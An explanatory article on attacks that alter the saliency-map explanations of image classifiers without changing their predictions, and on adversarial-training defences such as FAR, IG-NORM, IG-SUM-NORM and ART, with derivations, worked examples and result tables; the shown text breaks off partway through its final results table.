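# Adversarial training against attribution attacks: norm, correlation and cosine objectives and their limits

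## What is an attribution attack, and how is its damage measured?

An attribution attack is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that alters the explanation of the model's prediction but not the prediction itself. The explanation is an attribution, a vector that scores each input feature, such as a pixel, for its influence on the model's output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture, known as a saliency map. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers in 2017. From 2019 onwards, several groups adapted adversarial training, an existing method for protecting predictions, to keep attributions stable too.

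Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the attack with the example of a pathology model that labels a tissue image as malignant. A clinician may first examine the region that scores high in the attribution, or take the biopsy there. If someone has altered the image so that a different region scores high, the clinician looks in the wrong place, and checking only the label would not reveal the tampering. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, a framework for training models with robust attributions, add the example of credit scoring, where an attacker could make a low score appear to be based on the applicant's race.

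### From the input gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Let f(x) be the model's raw score, or logit, for the class it predicts on input x. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines the attribution as

φ(x) = ∇ₓ f(x),

so each pixel's entry is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes. Some authors, Ghorbani and Ivankay among them, keep only the absolute values.

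A gradient describes the model at a single point, so it can miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common activation function, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and x gets no credit for the change, even though it is the only input.

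Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. In the one-variable example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole of the change.

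The reference input should represent the absence of a signal. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, for which the output is near zero. Every purely black pixel then gets a score of zero, whatever the gradient, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero.

IG has a property called completeness: its scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the reference input,

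Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for ReLU networks because it requires F to be differentiable only almost everywhere. In practice a program replaces the integral by a sum over m points on the path:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k from 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Completeness also provides a way to check the sum. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, m, the number of steps, is too small.

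The same authors argued that IG is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, then proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms. Satisfying these axioms does not protect an attribution from tampering. If a perturbed image produces the same output as the original, completeness fixes the sum of its scores but not how that sum is spread over the pixels.

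### The attacker's problem

Ghorbani and colleagues write the attack as a constrained optimisation. Given an input x, an attribution method I and a measure D of the difference between two attributions, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that

maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x.

The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. For finite p, the ℓp norm of δ is (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the inputs within distance ε of x in that norm form the ℓp ball of radius ε. A small ε keeps the change invisible to people. In this setting, the attacker has full access to the model, since the search uses its gradients.

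Ivankay and colleagues define attribution robustness as 1 minus the largest dissimilarity that any perturbation in the ball can cause without changing the predicted class. An attack may not find the worst such perturbation, so a measured score can overstate this robustness but never understate it.

Harmful perturbations exist because a small change in the input can change the gradient sharply while barely changing the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear in the input and its gradient is piecewise constant. A small step across the border between two pieces therefore changes the gradient abruptly but hardly affects the output. For a smooth model, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient under a perturbation δ by Hδ, where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to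 the input. H describes the input curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. A linear model has H = 0, so no perturbation can change its gradient.

They also work through a model with a single nonlinear unit, S = g(wᵀx). The perturbation δ = ε sign(w) changes the importance of each feature by the relative amount

ε‖w‖₁ × g″(wᵀx)/g′(wᵀx).

With ‖w‖₂ held fixed, ‖w‖₁ can grow with the number of pixels, which suggests that large images are easier to attack than small ones. However, the gradient of this model always lies along w, so a perturbation changes every feature's score by the same relative amount and leaves their order unchanged. Reordering requires more than one unit, so this argument about how far a gradient can move leaves open how much a ranking can change.

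### The iterative feature importance attack

Ghorbani and colleagues solve the attacker's problem approximately with the iterative feature importance attack (IFIA), which most later studies use to test their defences. Its most common form, the top-k attack, runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution of the original image, take absolute values and scale them so that they sum to one. Record the set B of the k highest-scored pixels.
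2. Define D as minus the sum of the scores that the pixels in B receive on the perturbed image. D grows as these pixels lose importance.
3. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the image and move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result so that no pixel lies further than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of iterations. From all the images produced on the way, return the one with the largest D among those that keep the original label.

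Other choices of D give other attacks. The mass-centre attack maximises the distance between the score-weighted centres of the two maps. A third version maximises the total score inside a region of the image the attacker picks.

Step 3 is difficult in ReLU networks because the attribution is built from gradients, so the gradient of D involves second derivatives of the model, which are zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. They compute the perturbation on the smoothed network and then use it to attack the original one.

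### What the first attacks achieved

The main test used images from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 512 images were drawn at random from those that SqueezeNet, a pretrained network, classified correctly. The attacks targeted three kinds of attribution: the input gradient, IG with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network relative to a reference input. Each attack ran for 300 iterations. For comparison, the test also included random noise that shifted every pixel by +ε or −ε.

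The attacks changed no labels and did not significantly change the model's confidence. At ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the noise alone left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of attribution. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both this overlap and Spearman's rank correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, far more than the noise did. The two attacks scored about the same, although the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. Of the three kinds of attribution, IG was the hardest to attack.

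Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random noise reshuffled scores only locally and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a map with a low overlap score can still look much the same to a person. This is less of a concern for attacks on a chosen region. In one example, the model correctly labelled a picture as a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the attribution moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

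On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, the two attacks again did more damage than random noise, and IG was again the most robust. Attributions were more robust overall than on the larger images. This is consistent with the argument about dimension, but the experiment also used a different network, so it does not isolate the effect of image size.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports exact averages for IG on ordinarily trained models. On Flower, a dataset of flower photographs, IFIA left 8.12% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, and only 0.1% on one picture of a windflower. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, 54.16% of the top 100 pixels stayed in place. The averages cover only test images that the model classified correctly, and the difference between them shows how much the damage depends on the data and on k.

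Some newer attacks work differently from IFIA. For each image it attacks, *eXIAA* (2025) selects three images from the class that the model ranks second and uses them to build the perturbation. It attacks saliency maps, IG and a method related to DeepLIFT, on a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). The model's confidence in its original prediction changed by less than 5% on average, except at high values of one attack parameter, where the change could exceed 10%.

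### Attacks towards a chosen explanation

The top-k attack is untargeted: it drives the attribution away from the original and does not care where it ends up. A targeted attack reproduces an explanation that the attacker has chosen in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that this is possible for entire maps, including one that spelled out a sentence declaring the explanation manipulated. They minimise the loss

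‖h(x̃) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

over the perturbed image x̃, where h is the attribution, hᵗ the target map, g the vector of the network's outputs and γ a weight. The first term pulls the attribution towards the target. The second holds all the outputs near their original values, a stricter demand than an unchanged label. As in IFIA, softplus replaces ReLU during the search, and the test of the finished image uses the original network.

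Dombrowski and colleagues applied the attack to 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods, including the input gradient and IG, on the ImageNet classifier VGG-16. The target map for each image was the explanation of another randomly selected image. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures. The loss does not limit the size of the perturbation, so the setting differs from an attack inside an ℓp ball. They measured the similarity between the original and perturbed images afterwards and confirmed it by eye.

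They describe the earlier attacks as untargeted, with unstructured effects. That fits the top-k attack, but the version that moves importance into a chosen region falls between an untargeted attack and one that aims for a particular map. A defence that works against an attacker who only wants to disturb the map may not work against one who wants a particular map.

### Measuring the change

Let a and b be the attributions of the original and perturbed inputs, each with d features. The literature on defences uses the following measures.

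- The ℓ1 distance is Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, and the ℓ2 distance is √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²). Both are zero when the attributions are identical.
- Cosine similarity is Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It ignores their lengths.
- Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries: Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (‖a − ā‖₂ ‖b − b̄‖₂).
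- Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features of a that are also among the k highest-scored features of b.
- Kendall's rank correlation is τ = 2/(d(d − 1)) × Σ sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) sign(bᵢ − bⱼ), with the sum over all pairs i < j. It counts the pairs that both attributions rank in the same order, subtracts those they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs.

For example, the original attribution a = (3, 2, 1) and the perturbed attribution b = (3, 1, 2) each score three features, which form three pairs. Both rank the first feature above the other two, so they agree on two pairs, but they disagree on the order of the second and third features. Kendall's rank correlation is therefore (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The table adds the other measures and two more perturbed attributions, one that doubles every score in a and one that adds 1 to each.

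| Perturbed attribution b | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Top-2 intersection | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (6, 4, 2) | 6 | 3.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3, 2) | 3 | 1.73 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the scores produces the largest distances in the table but does not change the ranking of the features. Adding a constant to every score lowers the cosine similarity slightly and does not change the Pearson correlation.

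Defences are usually judged by top-k intersection and Kendall's rank correlation, because readers of a saliency map are thought to care about which pixels matter most and in what order. Chen and colleagues chose Kendall's measure over Spearman's because Spearman's was often too high on GTSRB and Flower given how the maps looked. Unlike top-k intersection, Kendall's correlation gives equal weight to every pair of pixels, including the many pairs in which neither pixel is important, so it was still 0.4978 on the Flower model that kept only 8.12% of its top 1,000 pixels.

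Neither score can serve directly as a training objective. Gradient descent relies on how the objective changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and a slight change usually leaves a ranking the same. Suppose the perturbed attribution in the example moves from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1.4, 1.6). The second and third features are much closer to their original order, but Kendall's rank correlation stays at 1/3. It jumps to 1 only once the second score overtakes the third. The derivative is zero on either side of the jump and does not exist at the jump. Top-k intersection behaves the same way, so even the top-k version of IFIA uses a sum of scores instead of the overlap. As a substitute during training, Chen and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm, Ivankay and colleagues use Pearson correlation, and Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine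 Similarity*, use cosine similarity.

### Ordinary adversarial training

Researchers have tried to make attributions robust with smoother activation functions, with explicit penalties on input curvature and with adversarial training, according to the overview in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). These approaches overlap, since a penalty can itself depend on a search for bad perturbations. That search comes from ordinary adversarial training, which protects the predicted class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as one min-max problem:

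min over θ of Σ max L(θ, x̃, y), with the maximum over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the classification loss and y for the correct label, and the sum runs over the training examples. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation of each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the update

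xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where η is the step size and Π returns the image to the allowed ball whenever a step has left it. A single step of size ε gives an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. IFIA is essentially the same procedure with the change in attribution, D, in place of the classification loss. The min-max problem above contains no such term, so any stability it brings to attributions is a by-product, and the defences against attribution attacks put the missing term into the objective.

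## How does adversarial training change when the explanation is the target?

FAR, a general framework by Ivankay and colleagues, adds the change in attribution to the adversarial training objective. The user chooses an attribution method I, a measure D of the difference between two attributions, and a weight λ for the attribution term. D must be smooth, which rules out top-k intersection and Kendall's rank correlation.

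The template has a separate form and a joint form. The separate form keeps the classification loss on the original image and adds the largest change in attribution that any nearby image can cause:

min over θ of Σ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ max D(I(x̃), I(x)) ].

The joint form uses one perturbed image for both purposes, the image that makes the sum of classification loss and attribution change as large as possible:

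min over θ of Σ max [ L(θ, x̃, y) + λ D(I(x̃), I(x)) ].

Both formulas take the maximum over images x̃ within distance ε of x. Ivankay and colleagues also allow a fixed target map in place of I(x) for datasets that include a correct explanation for each image.

### What each form protects

The separate form only requires the model to classify the original images correctly, so it doesn't penalize a perturbed image that changes the predicted class. Ivankay and colleagues trained both forms with Pearson correlation as the basis of D, calling the separate version AAT and the joint version AdvAAT. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a PGD attack. AAT scored 0.0% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.02% on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. AdvAAT scored 77.1% and 61.1%, and ordinary adversarial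 training scored 92.7% and 68.2%. AdvAAT therefore gave up some protection of the prediction in exchange for stable attributions.

They concluded that robust predictions help to make attributions robust, but that the reverse holds only to a limited extent. The choice of D matters here as well. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, point out that for an attribution with the completeness property,

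|F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ ‖I(x̃) − I(x)‖₁.

The change in output equals the sum of the changes in the scores, so the output cannot move further than the ℓ1 distance between the original and perturbed scores. A high Pearson correlation sets no such limit. If every score in I(x̃) is a tenth of its original value, the correlation is still 1, but the output also falls to a tenth (assuming it is zero at the reference input), and another class may overtake it. Consistent with this, IG-NORM, a separate-form objective that Chen and colleagues based on the ℓ1 norm, kept an adversarial accuracy of 81.43% on MNIST. The two groups ran their own training and tests, so their results are only roughly comparable.

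### One training step

For a single image x, a training step in the separate form goes as follows.

1. Compute the attribution I(x) with the current weights θ.
2. Pick a starting image x̃ inside the ball around x.
3. Hold θ fixed. Compute I(x̃) and D, find the gradient of D with respect to x̃, move x̃ a small step in the direction that increases D, and project it back into the ball if it has left. Repeat this a set number of times.
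4. Hold x̃ fixed. Compute the whole objective, including both attributions, find its gradient with respect to θ, and update the weights.

In step 3 of the joint form, the search instead follows the gradient of L + λD. For the separate form, Ivankay and colleagues search with IFIA and stop once the predicted class changes. They drop this check for the joint form because that search is also meant to find perturbations that cause misclassification.

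If the search in step 2 starts at x, the gradient of a smooth D gives it no direction, because D is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. Chen and colleagues, Singh and colleagues and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) all start from a random point in the ball.

### Why the search needs second derivatives

The search in step 3 has the same problem as IFIA. If the attribution is the input gradient, the gradient of D with respect to x̃ is Hv, where H is the input Hessian at x̃ and v is the gradient of D with respect to the attribution scores. For the logits of a ReLU network, H is zero almost everywhere, so the search has no gradient to follow and stays at its starting point. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes the inner maximisation as impossible for ReLU networks for this reason and approximates the Hessian instead.

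The attribution can still jump at the border between two linear pieces, but the derivatives on either side contain no trace of the jump.

With IG the search does move, because each score contains the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which has its own derivative. However, it can move in the wrong direction. An example is the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with reference input 0. For every x above 1 the output is 1, so by completeness the IG score is also 1, and its true rate of change at x = 2 is zero. A program that differentiates the usual sum over points on the path gets 1/2, because it differentiates the factor x but treats the average gradient along the path, which is 1/2 at x = 2, as a constant. The average gradient is actually 1/x, since the flat part takes up more of the path as x grows, and its decrease exactly cancels the increase in the factor x. The missing term comes from the kink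 at 1, where the second derivative of ReLU does not exist.

Step 4 also differentiates an attribution, but with respect to the weights, where the difficulty is milder. When a single unit f(x) = u · ReLU(wx) is active, its input gradient is uw. This gradient depends on u and w, so it provides a usable signal for updating the weights even though the second derivative with respect to x is zero.

### The softplus surrogate

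The usual remedy is softplus, the smooth approximation to ReLU that Ghorbani and colleagues used in the original attack. Its second derivative at z, the input to a unit, is

β σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is a bump centred on the kink, with height β/4 and width proportional to 1/β. A unit close to switching on or off now contributes to the gradient of D, so the search can move towards the border where the attribution jumps.

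With a large β, softplus follows ReLU closely but leaves a signal only for units with z very close to 0. A small β gives weight to units that a perturbation of size ε could never switch. For a unit with z = 0.1, the second derivative is 0.25 at β = 1, 1.97 at β = 10, 0.33 at β = 50 and 0.005 at β = 100. For IG, a large β also makes the bump in the second derivative so narrow that it can fall between two of the points where the program evaluates the gradient.

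When Ivankay and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST model with different values of β, the measured top-k intersection changed considerably. At extreme values, the second derivatives vanished and IFIA failed to find good perturbations, so a model can look robust merely because the attacker chose β badly. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues found that raising β during training first improved robustness and then reduced it. They settled on β = 50, while Ivankay and colleagues used β = 1.

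The two groups also put softplus in different places. Singh and colleagues use it throughout the attribution loss and keep ReLU for the classification loss, so their penalty acts on the attributions of a smoothed network. Ivankay and colleagues keep ReLU for both the output and the attribution and substitute softplus only where a second derivative appears, so their penalty acts on the attributions that a user of the ReLU network would see. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) offers some support for partial substitution, though it studied predictions rather than attributions. It kept ReLU in the forward pass of a ResNet-50 and used a smooth approximation only when computing gradients, which produced more robust predictions than ReLU alone.

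Another way round the problem is to explain a different output. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* attributes the log-probability of a class instead of its logit. The log-probability is the logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z now stands for the vector of logits. That second term is curved, so the second derivatives are non-zero even in a ReLU network and an evaluation needs no change of activation function. Up to sign, the Hessian is

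Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and J contains the input gradients of all the logits. This expression shrinks towards zero when the model puts nearly all the probability on one class, which suggests a weak search signal for confident predictions. It also contains no information about the jumps at the borders.

Chen and colleagues compute attributions for the classification loss, which with the usual cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the correct class. They compute the second derivatives with automatic differentiation in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Training became very unstable as their networks got deeper, and they suspected the second derivatives were responsible.

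### Searching for new points or reusing old ones

Searching for the perturbation that changes an attribution most takes a lot of computation, so some methods avoid it. Wang and Kong define IGR, their cosine-based regulariser, using the perturbation that maximises the angle between the attributions of the original and perturbed images. In their experiments, they don't search for that perturbation. They combine IGR with ordinary adversarial training or one of two variants, TRADES and MART, and compute the attribution penalty on the perturbed images these methods already generate to attack the prediction.

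An image that raises the classification loss does not necessarily change the explanation. Suppose the score of the correct class is f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂², the classification loss rises as this score falls, and the original input is (0, 0) with ε = 0.1. The input gradient is (1, 20x₂), so the original attribution is (1, 0). A PGD attack ends up at (−0.1, 0), where the score is lowest within the ball, and the attribution there is still (1, 0). At (0, 0.1), however, the attribution is (1, 2), so the second feature outranks the first. A penalty computed at the PGD point is zero for any choice of D, so the training step does not correct this weakness.

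Wang and Kong's results do not settle how often this happens in practice. Adding their regulariser to ordinary adversarial training slightly lowered the top-k intersection on MNIST, from 34.35% to 33.40%, but raised it from 32.00% to 53.36% on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. Reused points can evidently be good enough, but all of these models used them, so it is unclear whether a dedicated search would have helped on MNIST.

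Singh and colleagues take the opposite shortcut by searching only for the image that maximises the attribution loss, then computing the classification loss on that image too. This gives the prediction some protection, but less than ordinary adversarial training, which searches for images that attack the prediction directly. Adversarial accuracy was 37.58% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.07% for ordinary adversarial training, and 33.08% on Flower, compared with 69.85%.

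The inner maximisation can also omit some of the terms that the training loss penalises. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* leaves out one of its regularisers because including it would require an extra IG calculation for a wrong class at every iteration.

### Cost and settings

Most of the extra computation comes from nesting two loops. Each search step computes an attribution, and each IG attribution needs a gradient at each of its m points, or segments. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 40 search steps with 10 segments, or 400 gradients per image for each weight update. An ordinary PGD attack with 40 steps needs 40. The program must also differentiate each of the 400 gradients again. Second derivatives slow training even without a search. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, a simple penalty on the input gradient made training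 about four times slower. Reusing PGD images removes the search, but the weight update still needs the IG calculations.

The search took most of the training time, so Chen and colleagues used at most 10 segments in the search and usually 50 in the weight update. The search therefore maximises a coarser version of the attribution than the update penalises. Using fewer search steps also saves time, and Singh and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that accuracy and robustness levelled off after three steps.

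Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with m, the number of segments in the weight update, ranging from 10 to 100. A larger m approximates the integral better, but the top-k intersection did not rise steadily with m. It was 67.14% at m = 10, 71.36% at m = 50, 63.55% at m = 60 and 59.70% at m = 100. The two lowest scores came with the two highest adversarial accuracies, both about 89%, so those runs may have struck a different balance between protecting the prediction and protecting the attribution. Chen and colleagues kept m = 50, the best value. Ordinary adversarial training scored 62.56% on the same data, so IG-NORM's entire advantage here depended on a setting that should only affect numerical precision.

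The weight λ controls the balance more directly. Chen and colleagues found that training failed to converge if λ was too large and produced little attribution robustness if it was too small. They tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the most robust attributions. Singh and colleagues found that both kinds of robustness improved up to about λ = 0.75, while accuracy on unperturbed images began to fall. Using the joint form on Fashion-MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues found that attribution robustness rose with λ and leveled off above 1, while adversarial accuracy fell.

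The bound ε sets the maximum size of a perturbation. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Ivankay and colleagues used values from 0.3 on MNIST down to 0.01 on Restricted ImageNet. They used the same ε and number of search steps in training and testing, so their scores do not measure how the models would behave under a larger perturbation or a longer attack.

### Existing objectives as special cases

Ivankay and colleagues show that several earlier objectives follow from particular choices of I and D. Setting λ = 0 in the joint form gives ordinary adversarial training straight away. Chen and colleagues reach it by a more informative route. Take the separate form with λ = 1, let I be the IG of the classification loss with the original image x as the reference input, and let D simply add up the scores. By completeness the scores sum to L(x̃) − L(x), with θ and y left out for brevity, so the objective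 for one image becomes

L(x) + max [L(x̃) − L(x)] = max L(x̃).

Ordinary adversarial training thus already protects attributions, but only weakly, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. Two pixels with scores of +5 and −5 together add nothing to it, however much the attribution has changed. Replacing the sum with the ℓ1 norm prevents this cancellation and gives the IG-NORM objective.

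A cruder approximation of IG, using a single segment, makes the objective take much less computation. The score of pixel i is then (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂L/∂xᵢ, with the gradient evaluated at the original image. The largest ℓ1 norm of these scores in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so there is no need to search for the worst perturbation. This objective is input gradient regularisation, an older method that penalises the size of the gradient.

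| Objective | Form | Attribution I | Measure D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Joint, λ = 0 | None needed | None needed |
| Input gradient regularisation | Separate | IG of the loss from x to x̃, one segment | ℓ1 norm |
| IG-NORM | Separate | IG of the loss from x to x̃ | ℓ1 norm |
| IG-SUM-NORM | Joint | IG of the loss from x to x̃ | ℓ1 norm |
| AAT | Separate | IG of the logit, black reference input | (1 − Pearson correlation)/2 |
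| AdvAAT | Joint | IG of the logit, black reference input | (1 − Pearson correlation)/2 |

The method of Singh and colleagues, known as ART, fits less neatly. It never compares the attributions of the original and perturbed images. It trains the gradient of the correct class to point in the same direction as the image itself, and the gradient of the strongest wrong class to point elsewhere. The justification is an upper bound. If g is the gradient of the correct class, the triangle inequality gives

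max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε,

so a gradient that stays close to the image throughout the ball cannot change much. Such closeness is sufficient but not necessary, since a linear model's gradient is constant whether or not it resembles the image.

Ivankay and colleagues recover ART from the separate form by treating the similarity between gradient and image as the attribution, with zero as the target. The match is not exact, because their derivation computes the classification loss on the original image, while the published ART algorithm computes it on the perturbed one. They also criticize ART because a black pixel has the value zero and contributes nothing to the similarity whatever its gradient, which leaves most of an MNIST image without a training signal. Objectives that compare two attributions directly do not depend on the input in this way, and they can also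 handle inputs such as text, where a gradient and an input value have no common scale.

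## What do norm penalties on attributions achieve?

The most direct way to stabilise an attribution is to measure its change with an ℓp norm and penalise the result. Chen and colleagues do this with the ℓ1 norm. Let IG(x, x̃) be the IG of the classification loss L at the perturbed image x̃, with the original image x in place of a black image as the reference input. Their IG-NORM objective for one training image is

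L(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁,

with the maximum over all x̃ within distance ε of x.

To obtain IG-SUM-NORM, they set λ = 1 and replace the norm with the plain sum of the scores plus β times their ℓ1 norm. By completeness the L(x) outside the maximum then drops out, as it did for ordinary adversarial training, and the objective becomes

max [ L(x̃) + β‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ ].

With β = 0, IG-SUM-NORM is ordinary adversarial training. A positive β also penalizes attribution changes that cancel in the sum. IG-SUM-NORM therefore keeps the full adversarial loss, while IG-NORM trains on the loss of the original image and protects the prediction only through the penalty.

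### What the penalty measures

People usually compare explanations by computing one map for x and one for x̃, both from a black image. IG-NORM instead penalises the IG along the short path from x to x̃. This IG equals the difference between the two maps if the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, as a linear model is, because each pixel's score then depends only on its start and end values. If pixels interact, the penalty can be much larger or much smaller than the difference between the maps.

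A norm penalty can be much larger than the change in the attribution map. For example, let f(x) = x₁x₂, with the output f in place of the loss for simplicity, and let the attacker move the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). With a black image as the baseline, IG gives each feature half of the output, so the map moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495), an ℓ1 distance of 0.01. Along the straight path from the original input to the perturbed one, the IG scores are (0.095, −0.105). The penalty is the ℓ1 norm of these scores, 0.2, which is twenty times the change in the map.

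Let f(x) = min(0.5, max(x₁, x₂)), and let the input move from (0.8, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.8). The output is 0.5 everywhere within 0.1 of the original input, so the gradients and the penalty are zero there. But along the path from the black image to the input, the output rises with the larger feature until it reaches 0.5. The attribution map therefore changes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0), reversing the ranking of the features while the penalty stays at zero. Only experiments can show whether a lower penalty also makes the maps that people see more stable.

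### Where the norm and the plain sum agree

The ℓ1 norm of the scores is at least as large as the absolute value of their sum. With λ = 1, IG-NORM is therefore at least as large as max L(x̃), the objective of ordinary adversarial training, so a small IG-NORM value guarantees a small adversarial loss. The gap between the two objectives comes from scores of opposite sign.

For a one-layer model there is no gap. Chen and colleagues consider losses of the form L = g(−y wᵀx), where the label y is +1 or −1 and g is non-negative, differentiable, non-decreasing and convex. Logistic regression is an example. The gradient of such a loss always lies along w, so IG divides the change in the loss among the pixels in proportion to wᵢδᵢ, where δ = x̃ − x:

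IGᵢ(x, x̃) = wᵢδᵢ / (wᵀδ) × [L(x̃) − L(x)].

The norm is largest at δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ), which moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. None of the scores is then negative, so nothing cancels and the norm equals the sum. Both objectives become

g(−y wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁).

For these models, IG-NORM adds nothing to ordinary adversarial training. In a deeper network, the gradient can change direction along the path, so the perturbation that changes the attribution most may produce large positive and negative scores that ordinary adversarial training would not penalize.

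Chen and colleagues also propose two extensions of the objective that they do not use in their experiments. One attributes the loss to neurons in a hidden layer instead of pixels. The other limits the average size of the perturbations across the dataset instead of each one's size, so an attacker could change one image a lot and another very little. After a standard relaxation, the search for each image maximises the change in attribution minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation.

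### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a small ResNet on GTSRB and Flower, then attacked the IG maps with IFIA. The attack's results varied between runs on a graphics processor, so they ran it three times on each image and kept the result with the lowest Kendall's correlation. The table gives their averages, with k = 1,000 for Flower and k = 100 for the other datasets.

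| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's rank correlation | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 46.61% | 0.1758 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 62.56% | 0.2422 | 98.40% | 92.47% |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 71.36% | 0.2841 | 98.74% | 81.43% |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.45% | 0.3111 | 98.34% | 88.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 39.01% | 0.4610 | 90.86% | 0.01% |
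| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 46.12% | 0.6251 | 85.73% | 73.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 59.22% | 0.6171 | 85.13% | 65.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.08% | 0.6747 | 85.44% | 70.26% |
| GTSRB | Natural | 54.16% | 0.6790 | 98.57% | 21.05% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary adversarial | 68.85% | 0.7520 | 97.59% | 83.24% |
| GTSRB | IG-NORM | 74.81% | 0.7555 | 97.02% | 75.24% |
| GTSRB | IG-SUM-NORM | 74.04% | 0.7684 | 95.68% | 77.12% |
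| Flower | Natural | 8.12% | 0.4978 | 86.76% | 0.00% |
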